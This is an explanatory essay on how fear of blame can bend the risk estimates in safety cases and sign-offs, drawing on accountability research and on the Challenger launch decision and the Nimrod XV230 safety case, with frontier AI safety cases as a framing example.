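# How blame for accidents distorts the risk estimates in AI assurance documents

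## What assurance documents are and how blame can bend their estimates

An assurance document is any document meant to justify confidence that a system is safe enough. Nuclear operators, aircraft makers and mining companies depend on them, and developers of advanced AI models now write them too. Work goes ahead once somebody signs the document, and if people later die, investigators start by looking at who signed it.

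These two uses can conflict. A manager deciding whether to launch needs the best available estimate of the risk. The person who supplies it also has a private interest in an estimate that will hold up at an inquiry or commit them to very little. When the two estimates differ, the document may contain the one that suits its author. The strength of this effect depends on blame allocation, the formal and informal rules that determine who gets punished after a bad outcome and for which kind of error. A liability shield is a document or estimate that protects its author or user from punishment. Money, organizational culture and honest mistakes can also distort an estimate, often in the same direction, which makes the effect of blame hard to isolate.

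### Who writes, signs and relies on them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance once meant following fixed design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave companies little reason to examine their own systems thoroughly. Under the newer approach, the developer writes the case, an internal or outside reviewer checks it, and a board or regulator relies on it to make a decision. Sometimes the regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision.

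A safety case has four parts, which Buhl and colleagues illustrate with a sketch for an imaginary AI model. The scope describes the model, who can use it and which safeguards are running. The objective is to keep the chance that the model causes an event killing a thousand or more people below one in ten million a year. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to do such harm, and the evidence consists of test results, expert consultation and reports by outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. The system counts as unsafe until the argument succeeds. Critics say sound safety cases are so hard to write and review that attempts usually produce false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

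A risk report is a developer's periodic written assessment of the catastrophic risk its AI models pose. Company staff write it, and its readers include the company's leaders as well as governments and members of the public, few of whom could repeat the tests. It may cover several models at once, and it need not conclude that any of them is safe.

An attestation is a signed statement by a named person or body that a safety claim is true. Finance uses similar statements. Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after Enron collapsed, requires directors to evaluate their company's controls over financial reporting and auditors to give an opinion on those controls for investors to rely on. As the rule was coming into force, the accounting scholar Michael Power observed in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that auditors had long hesitated to publish such opinions because they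 feared liability.

Sign-off means approving a document so that work can go ahead. Unlike an attestation, which is a claim that can be true or false, a sign-off is a permission, which can only be wise or unwise. In practice one signature often serves as both, which gives a manager who wants to grant the permission a reason to make the claim.

### What a very small probability means

The limit in the sketch above, a risk of one in ten million a year, means that if ten million comparable systems each ran for a year, about one would have the accident. Nobody has that many comparable systems, so for a new rocket or a new AI model the figure is a degree of belief, which its author bases on component tests, analogies and judgment.

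Experience is a poor check on such a belief. Suppose the stated risk is one in ten million a year but the true risk is one in a thousand. The chance of ten years without an accident is 99% (0.999 to the tenth power) at the true risk and 99.9999% at the stated one, so an accident-free decade is to be expected either way. Showing with 95% confidence that a constant annual risk is below p takes roughly 3/p accident-free system-years, which is 3,000 for a risk of one in a thousand and thirty million for a risk of one in ten million. A single accident would be far more informative, because the chance of one within the decade is about one in a hundred at the true risk and one in a million at the stated one. An author can therefore understate a small risk for a whole career and see only apparent confirmation until an accident happens.

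The check is easier where events are common. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of all the things a well-calibrated person rates as 70% likely, about 70% occur. The test needs many judgments, because a general who gave a battle a 70% chance of success and lost may just have been unlucky. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 national security officials of more than forty countries. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 58% of the time. About 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had made every judgment with less certainty.

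The officials were badly overconfident even though they were answering survey questions on a training course and had little reason to fear blame. An overconfident safety estimate therefore doesn't prove that anyone was protecting themselves. Forecasters can also be underconfident, as Friedman shows by citing an earlier analysis of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. He brings up blame when explaining why the US intelligence agencies have traditionally resisted systematic scoring of their judgments. They argued that the results could expose analysts to excessive criticism.

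### Theories of blame

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about escaping blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. As a result, politicians scapegoat, pass the buck, and even surrender discretion that they could use to win credit. Giving up discretion has a similar appeal in safety work, because an engineer who applies an agreed formula and compares the answer with a fixed limit has made no personal choice that anyone can attack.

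Christopher Hood later extended the analysis to government organizations more widely and distinguished blame makers from blame takers. A named signature helps settle in advance who the blame taker will be. The psychologists Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, suggest that the more an outcome depends on luck, the more a government may be tempted to push responsibility for mistakes onto its agencies, and from there onto individual analysts.

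Power described what this does to the experts. An auditor's primary risk is that a client's accounts are materially wrong. The secondary risk is that the auditor will lose money or reputation over it. Power argued that professions, insurers and governments, whose job is to handle primary risks for other people, were spending more and more of their effort on secondary ones. He expected auditors' reports to become standardized, defensively worded and uninformative. He thought university references had already become like this, and employers had begun hiring consultants to get the information that references no longer contained. In a later book, *Organized Uncertainty* (2008), Power argued that the rise of risk management has more to do with accountability and legitimacy than with real dangers.

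Power thought that teachers and accountants who write defensively were acting rationally, not in bad faith, and that none of them would gain by stopping alone. He also doubted that lawsuits were the main cause. Secondary risk management had become part of how organizations operate, so changing liability law would reduce it only slightly. He raised a fair objection himself, that the two risks are the same for a company whose main asset is its name. He answered that individuals inside the company still face personal consequences if they are blamed. The lecture relies on examples and predictions rather than measurements, so it is better evidence that such behavior exists than of how common it is.

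Self-protection can also lead people to overstate danger, as one of Power's examples shows. When Britain tightened its money-laundering rules, the press expected accountants and lawyers to flood the authorities with defensive reports, because the penalty was for failing to report. The direction of the distortion depends on which error gets punished. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, apply this reasoning to US agencies, which critics attacked first for missing the September 11 plot and then for finding weapons in Iraq that did not exist. An analyst has to sort ambiguous evidence into "threat" and "no threat", and some dangerous cases look just like harmless ones. Lowering the threshold for a warning catches more threats but raises more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Moving the threshold doesn't make the analyst any better at telling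 the cases apart, which takes better information or better methods. Alternating blame only moves the threshold up and down, a cycle that Tetlock and Mellers call "accountability ping-pong", and it encourages agencies to obscure their track records so that critics have less to attack.

A safety engineer can honestly raise or lower the level of risk that warrants an alarm, and may reasonably prefer ten false alarms to one crash. The estimate becomes distorted when the engineer changes the stated probability to suit such a preference. Someone who believes the risk is 1% might write 10% to make sure that management acts, or 0.1% because the last person to raise an alarm lost a promotion. A reader of the document cannot then recover the original estimate.

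### What the accountability experiments found

None of this establishes that people judge worse when they have to answer for their judgments. Psychologists have tested the question for decades, and many of their results favor accountability. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research to work out when accountability reduces errors of judgment, has no effect or amplifies them. A more recent review, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. It reports many desirable effects on individual decisions but cautions that laboratory findings do not always apply to public administration.

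Accountability has some benefits that a safety regulator would want. Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which people who expected to explain themselves gave better-calibrated probabilities and paid more attention to evidence against their own view. In other experiments, accountable people kept putting money into failing investments, or let weakly relevant details and plausible nonsense sway them.

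The two groups of results differ because the conditions of accountability differ. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. He said it improves only when people expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and feel no pressure to justify what they have already said or done. Under those conditions the safest course is to anticipate objections, but when people know the audience's opinion, it is easier to adopt that opinion.

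It also matters whether people answer for their process or for the outcome. Under process accountability, an evaluator judges how someone reached a decision, with little regard to how it turned out, while under outcome accountability only the result counts. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, found that process accountability mostly works better in laboratory studies, including for calibration. One explanation is that people who know a defensible method will protect them from blame are less stressed and can think more flexibly than people who may be blamed for bad luck.

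Patil and colleagues doubt these studies for two reasons. First, experimenters usually defined a good process only vaguely, so participants had to think hard about what they could defend under questioning. Real organizations, however, have manuals. Where everyone knows the approved procedure, process accountability may reward people for following it even when it is defective, and give them an excuse when things go wrong. Second, experimenters tended to treat the process group more respectfully, often interviewing them about their reasoning, and that alone may account for some of the benefit.

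A much longer experiment had the opposite result. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, had 1,850 people forecast political events for ten months, with random assignment to groups that answered for process, outcomes or both. They used the Brier score, a squared-error penalty on which zero is perfect. Combined forecasts averaged 0.28 for the outcome group, 0.30 for the mixed group and 0.33 for the process group. A group with no accountability scored 0.41, but its members had entered the study by a different route, so the comparison is loose. The process group's written explanations, however, were more useful to other forecasters.

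For assurance documents, the important detail is how often outcomes arrive. The forecasters could attempt as many as 137 questions, received a score whenever one closed, about three times a month, and lost little from a bad score. Someone who signs for a dam or an aircraft may see no outcome for thirty years and then a single one that ends their career. Both situations involve outcome accountability, but the experiment tested only the forecasters' kind. The signer also probably lacks the other favorable conditions, because managers seldom hide their wish to proceed and a refusal may contradict the signer's earlier approvals.

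There is less evidence from working professionals. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff of several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting to review advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they had to answer to, rather than the most accurate information. This resembles a defensive decision, which protects the decision-maker at the organization's expense, although the simulation involved no risk of catastrophe.

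### An illustration: the signer's choice

A small calculation, with invented numbers, makes the mechanism easier to follow. A signer who approves a system will suffer a loss L if an accident follows. Refusing to sign carries a certain cost C, such as a delayed project and an angry employer. The signer puts the chance of an accident at p. A document in the file removes a share s of the loss, because the signer can point to the analysis and to everyone else who accepted it. A signer who weighs nothing else signs when

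p × L × (1 − s) < C

which is to say, whenever the risk is below C / (L × (1 − s)).

Let L be 1,000 and C be 5. With no document (s = 0), the signer accepts risks up to 0.5%. If the document removes 80% of the loss (s = 0.8), the limit rises to 2.5%, five times as high, although the system is no safer and the signer's beliefs have not changed. At s = 0.9 the limit is 5%. Commercial pressure also raises the limit, and doubling C to 10 doubles each of these figures. Someone who sees only the signature cannot tell how much of it is due to money and how much to protection from blame.

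So far only the decision has changed, and the estimate is still honest. The signer gains a reason to misstate the risk once the protection depends on what the document says. Suppose the 80% reduction applies only if the stated risk is below 1%, and the signer privately believes it is 2%. Signing with the honest figure carries an expected loss of 20, refusing to sign carries a loss of 5, and signing with a stated risk of 0.9% carries an expected loss of 4. The false figure gives the signer the lowest expected loss, provided nobody can later show that the signer believed the risk was higher, which is hard to show for a rare event.

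Removing the shield would not guarantee good decisions. L and C cover only the signer's own stakes, and an accident may harm other people far more than the signer, so the signer could still accept too much risk. The signer could also be too cautious. If refusing does the signer little harm, say C = 0.5, an unshielded signer turns down every risk above 0.05%, including many that the public would gladly accept for the benefits. Careful work may not much reduce the signer's loss after an accident, because, as Tetlock and Mellers point out, people who know an outcome exaggerate how foreseeable it was and tend to judge a decision by its result. The formula also leaves out conscience and professional pride, which presumably stop many people from writing the 0.9%.

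### Where distortion can enter

Blame can affect at least six parts of an assurance document. The numerical risk estimate is the most visible, and in some parts a statistician could not detect the effect.

- The author chooses the evidence. A test that nobody ran cannot embarrass anyone, and a defeater (a stated reason to doubt a claim) does no harm to a signer if nobody writes it down. Omissions can be sincere, since a team that has survived enough warning signs may stop seeing them as warnings, a drift that sociologists call normalization of deviance.

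- The number itself may come from the most favorable of several defensible models. When many authors do this against the same limit, the result is bunching, a pile-up of reported values just on the permitted side. Business has a parallel in the division managers at H. J. Heinz who, as Tetlock and Mellers recount, earned bonuses only if profits rose on the previous year, and who produced steady growth by shifting the dates of shipments and paying early for services.

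- A threshold is the value that a risk measure must meet for work to continue. Somebody picks it, and can pick it after seeing the results. Buhl and colleagues insist that a developer must justify its thresholds as well as meet them.

- Narrowing the scope makes almost any claim easier to defend. The sketch for an AI model holds only for the stated safeguards and for a limited amount of later improvement. Outside those limits there is no argument at all, though users may carry on as if there were.

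- Wording can empty a sentence of content. "No evidence of a hazard" is equally true after a long search and after none, and an author who writes "unlikely" will never be clearly wrong. Words do not cure overconfidence, either: Friedman found similar biases whether officials answered in words or in numbers.

- A signer can approve subject to conditions, such as monitoring or a repair by next year. If people carry the conditions out, the risk falls. If nobody does, the estimate describes a system that does not exist, and the blame passes to whoever was supposed to do the monitoring.

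## NASA's failure estimates before the Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters that lift the shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol, a contractor, built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint with a pair of rubber O-rings. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. President Reagan appointed a commission to investigate the accident, led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state.

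The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes a series of written certifications for Challenger's last flight, which began with the contractors and moved up through NASA to a review about two weeks before launch. Joseph Kilminster, a Thiokol vice president, signed the certificate for the boosters on January 9. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on many earlier flights, but the commission found no mention of the problem in that certificate or anywhere else in several inches of readiness documents.

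### A thousandfold disagreement

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the report, the physicist and commission member Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight. The estimates ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. Feynman noted that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

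The higher figures were based on counts of failures. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Some of these were early failures of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature rockets. Special care with parts and inspection might bring the risk a little below 1 in 100, but he doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. A shuttle has two boosters, so the risk per flight is double the risk for one booster.

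Feynman made his own rough estimate for the liquid-fuel main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of operation, 13 of them in the first half. He allowed for one more unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so this gives a failure rate of 1 in 500 per engine per flight, not counting known problems that nobody had solved. Other estimates were 1 or 2 in 100 (an independent consultant), 1 in 300 (Marshall's engineers), 1 in 10,000 (engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer) and 1 in 100,000 (NASA management). The engineers therefore disagreed among themselves. The estimates follow each group's stake in the engine about as closely as they follow the division between engineers and managers, but four estimates are too few to show which mattered more.

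Feynman found no comparable derivation behind management's number. He quotes a NASA safety analysis from February 1985, written for missions that would carry a plutonium power supply. In it, NASA set aside the failure record of unmanned rockets because, with a crew aboard, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The analysis also favored "engineering judgment" over numerical probabilities, and he wondered why management's judgment differed so much from the engineers'. He suggested two possible reasons, neither of which involves fear of blame. Managers may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's perfection so that funding would continue, or they may have sincerely believed the figure, in which case they were barely communicating with their own engineers.

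NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two, about 1 in 68. The second was Columbia in 2003, after a piece of foam insulation struck its wing during launch, as Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been about 39%. The two losses rule out the managers' figure but are too few to confirm the engineers' figure with any precision. Before Challenger, the flight record could not have shown that either figure was wrong, because even at a risk of 1 in 100, the 24 earlier flights had a 79% chance of all returning safely.

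### The evening before the launch

On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol engineers learned that the temperature at the launch site might fall to 18°F overnight. Cold stiffens rubber, and the O-rings had to move into a gap within a fraction of a second of ignition. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, compared the effect to pushing a brick, instead of a sponge, into a crack. On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, the seals had been at 53°F and jet-black soot had blown past the primary ring. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, asked his colleagues in Utah to make sure engineers, not program managers, made the decision.

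The main teleconference began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time and linked Utah, Alabama and Florida. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative, which the Rogers Commission noted with surprise. Boisjoly presented his evidence. When asked to quantify his concern, he said he could not, and said only that the conditions were "away from goodness" in the existing data. Another participant pointed out that a flight at 75°F had also shown soot. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, then gave the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, asked Kilminster for his view, and Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

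Mulloy replied that the data did not change the accepted reasons for flying. By his own account, he also objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, which might keep NASA from flying until April. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch over the contractor's objection.

At about 10:30 Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion in Utah lasted about thirty. Jerry Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager there, said they needed to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint again for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Each stopped when he saw that he was not persuading them. Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin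 Wiggins, then agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that the primary ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the secondary ring would seal if the primary failed.

Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. Mulloy's superior asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Every site had been on mute during the private discussion, so NASA's staff had not heard the engineers object a second time. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing, and Kilminster signed and faxed it at about 11:45. The fax served as both an attestation that the joint was safe enough and Thiokol's sign-off.

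Marshall's director, William Lucas, had heard at about 7 p.m. that some people at Thiokol were worried about the seals in the cold. At 5 a.m. he asked about it and learned that the matter was resolved. He told the commission that he did not alert more senior officials because he had seen a document signed by Kilminster indicating that the temperature would not be significant. The officials with final authority over the launch testified that they had never heard of Thiokol's objections. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m. with its joints at about 31°F.

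### How the burden of proof moved

A readiness review normally required the contractor to show that its hardware was ready to fly. Boisjoly testified that on this evening the engineers instead had to prove beyond doubt that launching was unsafe. Lund also said that "the roles kind of switched", and that he had recognized this only days later. The managers tried to find a way to prove that the motor would fail, but could not.

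The data were too poor to prove either that the launch was safe or that it would fail. Suppose the evidence allowed for any chance of failure between 1% and 30%. The shuttle would stay on the ground if the contractor had to show that the launch was safe, and it would fly if the contractor had to show that the launch would fail, even though the evidence and everyone's honest estimate were the same in both cases. Even a perfect forecast might not have met the requirement to show failure, because five of the seals did not fail, as Feynman pointed out to Boisjoly at the hearing.

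The engineers also had stronger evidence than they presented. The participants had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no pattern. The Rogers Commission included the undamaged flights and found that all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is about 1 in 300, although the commission chose the cutoff between cold and warm after seeing the results.

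A second dispute, the next morning, ended the same way. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried that ice on the launch tower might strike the vehicle, and one of its vice presidents told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". NASA's managers took this as a reservation, not a refusal. The commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, but also that NASA appeared to be demanding proof that the launch was unsafe. Ice did not cause the accident. Whatever Rockwell intended, it could easily have defended its statement whether the launch succeeded or failed, but the statement did not stop the launch.

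### Two explanations

According to the first explanation, managers knew that the launch was dangerous and went ahead because delay was expensive. Congress had underfunded the program, which relied on fees for carrying commercial satellites, so more flights meant more income. NASA planned 24 flights a year by 1990, but the Rogers Commission found that nine flights in 1985 had already strained the system. Thiokol also had commercial reasons to go ahead. In July 1985 Boisjoly had warned that NASA might give the contract to a competitor if the company did not fix the joint in time. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer".

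Other evidence shows people clearing a known problem from the records. In July 1985 Mulloy placed a formal launch constraint on the shuttle because of O-ring damage, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger. Higher-level NASA managers did not know about the constraint. In December a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, wrote a letter asking to close the O-ring problem in the tracking system while his team was still trying to solve it. When the commission asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it."

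None of this proves that any manager expected a disaster. Mason said that NASA's harsh comments made little difference to him, and Hardy had been ready to accept a delay. Both men had an interest in testifying this way, but Boisjoly also reported that Hardy refused to overrule the contractor.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan also expected to find misconduct when she began her research, but she changed her mind after working through NASA's archived records. She argues that the managers' supposed violations followed NASA's rules and that the launch was a mistake. She set out this argument in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and summarized it in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998). Over several years, engineers and managers together came to treat evidence of a fault as normal, a process she calls the normalization of deviance. They first treated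 each new sign of damage as an increased risk, then analyzed it, found a local cause, made a repair and declared the risk acceptable. The next flights often came back undamaged, and the team judged later damage against what it had already accepted.

The joint's designers expected no erosion of the O-rings, but the second shuttle flight, in 1981, had erosion 0.053 inches deep. By 1984 Thiokol had calculated that erosion could reach 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory, so the team accepted the damage with a margin of about 5%. In April 1985 a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches, far more than the calculated maximum. The team attributed this to a leak test at too low a pressure, raised the pressure and kept flying. But higher test pressure could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings. Damage to the joints between segments had appeared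 on one of the first nine flights, and on more than half of the missions after the test pressure on those joints rose to 200 pounds per square inch. Feynman objected to officials who claimed a "safety factor of three" because the erosion had gone only a third of the way to failure. He wrote that a new bridge has no safety factor if one of its beams cracks a third of the way through.

Vaughan thinks schedule pressure shaped what seemed reasonable before anyone consciously weighed the pros and cons. The team followed every procedure, which reassured it that its conclusions were right. Reviewers elsewhere in NASA had to oversee a vehicle with 60 million parts, so they depended on what the team told them. On the evening before the launch, NASA demanded quantitative proof, which put the engineers at a disadvantage because they had mostly observations and hurried charts containing errors. By her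 account, all but one of Thiokol's engineers left the teleconference expecting more damage but no catastrophe.

Vaughan's account is most convincing about the years before the accident, when several of the later objectors had helped to justify flying. McDonald himself wrote to NASA in December 1985 asking it to close the O-ring problem. Her account is less convincing about the people who never accepted the damage. Marshall engineers warned of "catastrophic failure" in 1978, Boisjoly wrote in July 1985 that he feared the loss of a flight, and his colleague Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors. Her claim that nobody broke the rules also conflicts with the Rogers Commission's finding that NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management. Gradual acceptance probably explains why NASA kept flying the joint for so long. It explains less about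 the half hour in which four managers overruled their engineers, when pressure from a customer seems to have mattered more.

### What Vaughan's account implies for a theory of blame

A signer who adjusts an estimate to escape blame must have a more honest one in mind. If Vaughan is right, most of the booster team had no second estimate. They expected the launch to bring benefits, so a heavier penalty for causing an accident would have had little effect on them. Punishing them afterwards would also leave their successors with the same schedule, reports and idea of what damage was normal. Vaughan still supports punishment to hold people to account, but she would add frequent visits by regulators and require executives to set goals that their resources can support. She cites Peter Grabosky's review of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, only two of which showed careful weighing of costs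 and benefits.

The Challenger record contains some signs that people were thinking about blame, and the clearest favored caution. While his colleagues conferred in Utah, McDonald told NASA's managers that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a flight outside the motor's tested temperatures. Kilminster's fax gave others a signature to rely on, and Lucas did rely on it. But Kilminster signed all of Thiokol's flight readiness documents, so Hardy's request for one more is weak evidence that anyone was preparing a defense. Following procedure would have both reassured the team and protected it at an inquiry, and the testimony is not enough to separate the two motives.

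The way NASA framed its approvals may have mattered more than anyone's motive. Participants in its reviews judged whether a risk was acceptable, so an engineer who put the chance of losing the shuttle at 1 in 100 and a manager who put it at 1 in 100,000 could both honestly approve the same flight.

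## The Nimrod aircraft safety case

The people who approved the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, barely examined the fault that later destroyed one of the planes. This differs from Challenger, where the engineers who worried about the joints knew the fault well and argued about it late into the night before the launch.

On September 2, 2006, Royal Air Force (RAF) Nimrod XV230 was on a surveillance mission over Afghanistan and had just refueled in flight. Eleven minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute, the fire had breached the hull and the cabin lost pressure. The crew declared an emergency and turned toward Kandahar. They made their last radio contact five minutes after the first warning, and soon afterwards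 a Harrier pilot above them reported that XV230 had exploded. All 14 people aboard died.

The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to establish who was responsible and to examine how safety cases were compiled. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he concluded that fuel had ignited on a hot-air duct in the lower fuselage, in a bay that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The fuel had most probably overflowed during refueling, although a leaking coupling was also possible. Design flaws were introduced in three stages, when the manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, added an extra cooling pack to it in about 1979, and made in-flight refueling a permanent feature in about 1989.

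### Three organizations and one document

In September 2002 new regulations made safety cases compulsory for British military aircraft. Work on the Nimrod's safety case had begun in April 2001. It lasted until March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, which covered finding and assessing the hazards. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the fleet, accepted BAE's work and carried out the third phase, dealing with the remaining risks. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser.

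Haddon-Cave blames all three in the summary of his findings, which Parallel Project Training reproduces in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE had left 40% of the hazards "Open", with work on them unfinished, and 30% "Unclassified", with no risk category. For many of the open hazards, it only vaguely recommended further work. Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, the risk of fire from the hot-air duct.

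BAE presented its work at handover meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that BAE's staff gave the impression that the work was complete and ready for sign-off, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards they had left unresolved. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, he recalled that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

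The project team could have discovered the gaps by reading BAE's reports carefully, but it did not. It had given the job to a relatively junior person with little supervision. It also had not properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case, although its safety plan called for one. Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance* quotes Haddon-Cave's finding that the officer who signed had "failed to check carefully and query what he was signing".

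QinetiQ never clarified its role. It sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, asked no searching questions there, and later signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave found that this broke the relevant regulations and standards.

BAE's presentation lulled the project team and QinetiQ into what Haddon-Cave called a false sense of security. Each of the three could then draw reassurance from another. The project team had approval from QinetiQ, its independent adviser, and a report from the company that knew the design. QinetiQ was advising a customer who seemed content. BAE could take the customer's acceptance to mean that it had finished the job.

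Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three organizations has a 70% chance of noticing from the reports that nobody has assessed a fire hazard. If they review the reports independently, all three will miss the omission about 3% of the time (0.3 cubed). If two of them trust the third instead, the omission will go unnoticed 30% of the time. The file contains three signatures either way, so someone who sees only the file cannot tell whether the reviews were independent.

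### How "safe anyway" became an estimate

Haddon-Cave thought the whole process had been fatally undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for thirty years. Compiling the safety case therefore became a paperwork exercise. People who are already sure an aircraft is safe tend to see an open hazard as paperwork to finish.

The flight record was weaker evidence than it seemed. The aircraft had no permanent refueling equipment until about 1989, so the first twenty years provided no evidence about the danger of an overflow from it. Even the sixteen years up to 2005 could not rule out a serious risk. If the fleet had a 5% chance each year of losing an aircraft in this way, it would have had a 44% chance of losing none in sixteen years (0.95 to the sixteenth power). The aircraft were also aging, and the RAF was using them more heavily,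 over Kosovo, Iraq and Afghanistan.

There had also been warnings. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s alarmed nobody, which Haddon-Cave called the "normalization of deviance", using Vaughan's term. In November 2004, while the safety case was still in progress, a duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, and he thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call".

The project team then classified H73 as "Tolerable". George Baber, who had led the team and was an air commodore by the time of the coroner's inquest, explained the decision there. According to Army Technology, he said that the assessors had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have led to further action. A news report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)* dates the grading to a meeting in August 2004. According to the same report,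 Baber said the team would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly had it known what was learned later.

Assessors commonly rate a hazard by combining its severity with its likelihood. A fire in an unreachable bay was clearly severe, so its likelihood rating largely determined whether anyone had to act. If the assessors chose "improbable" because Nimrods had not caught fire in this way before, they based the estimate on an assumption that the aircraft was safe, and the estimate then appeared to confirm that assumption.

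Haddon-Cave believed that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. Such claims are easy to make in hindsight, and much of the wreckage had disappeared before investigators could examine it. But his claim does not depend on knowing where the fuel came from. Fuel from any of the likely sources would have needed the same duct to ignite it, and BAE had already listed that duct as hazard H73. An assessor who took H73 seriously needed only to ask what would happen if any fuel reached the duct.

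### Money, complacency and blame

In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of his review, Haddon-Cave describes the other pressures on the project team. After a defense review in 1998, the ministry's logistics organization had to cut its output costs by 20% in five years while being repeatedly reorganized. A former senior officer told him that the culture had changed, and by 2004 ambitious officers had to master budgets instead of airworthiness. Baber said he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed the tier of airworthiness supervision above him. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the personal failures of Baber and his colleague Michael Eagles, but did not excuse them.

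An RAF review team had warned in 1998 that the fleet had too few people for the work. The team's concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that year as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The team had described the conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands fairly accurately, and both trends got worse.

Neither the chapter nor the summary contains much evidence that anyone lowered the estimate for H73 to protect themselves at a future inquiry. BAE's silence at the handover is the closest example, but its more obvious purpose was to get the customer to accept unfinished work. Complacency and lack of time explain most of the rest, and people who believe an accident is practically impossible don't put much effort into preparing to be blamed for one.

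A heavier penalty for accidents would therefore have changed little. Suppose a signer would lose 1,000 units if an aircraft crashed, but thinks the chance of a crash is one in a million. The expected loss is 0.001, and doubling the penalty raises it only to 0.002. If there is instead a 10% chance that a superior will ask about the contents of the report, and a penalty of 5 for not having read it, the expected loss from signing it unread is 0.5, so this smaller penalty works even on people who are sure that nothing will go wrong.

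### "Paper safety" and the risk case

Haddon-Cave thought the problem went well beyond one aircraft, and that military safety cases had produced a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The phrase now appears in arguments about AI safety cases. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* quotes his image of a paper "vault" where people could deposit risks and forget about them.

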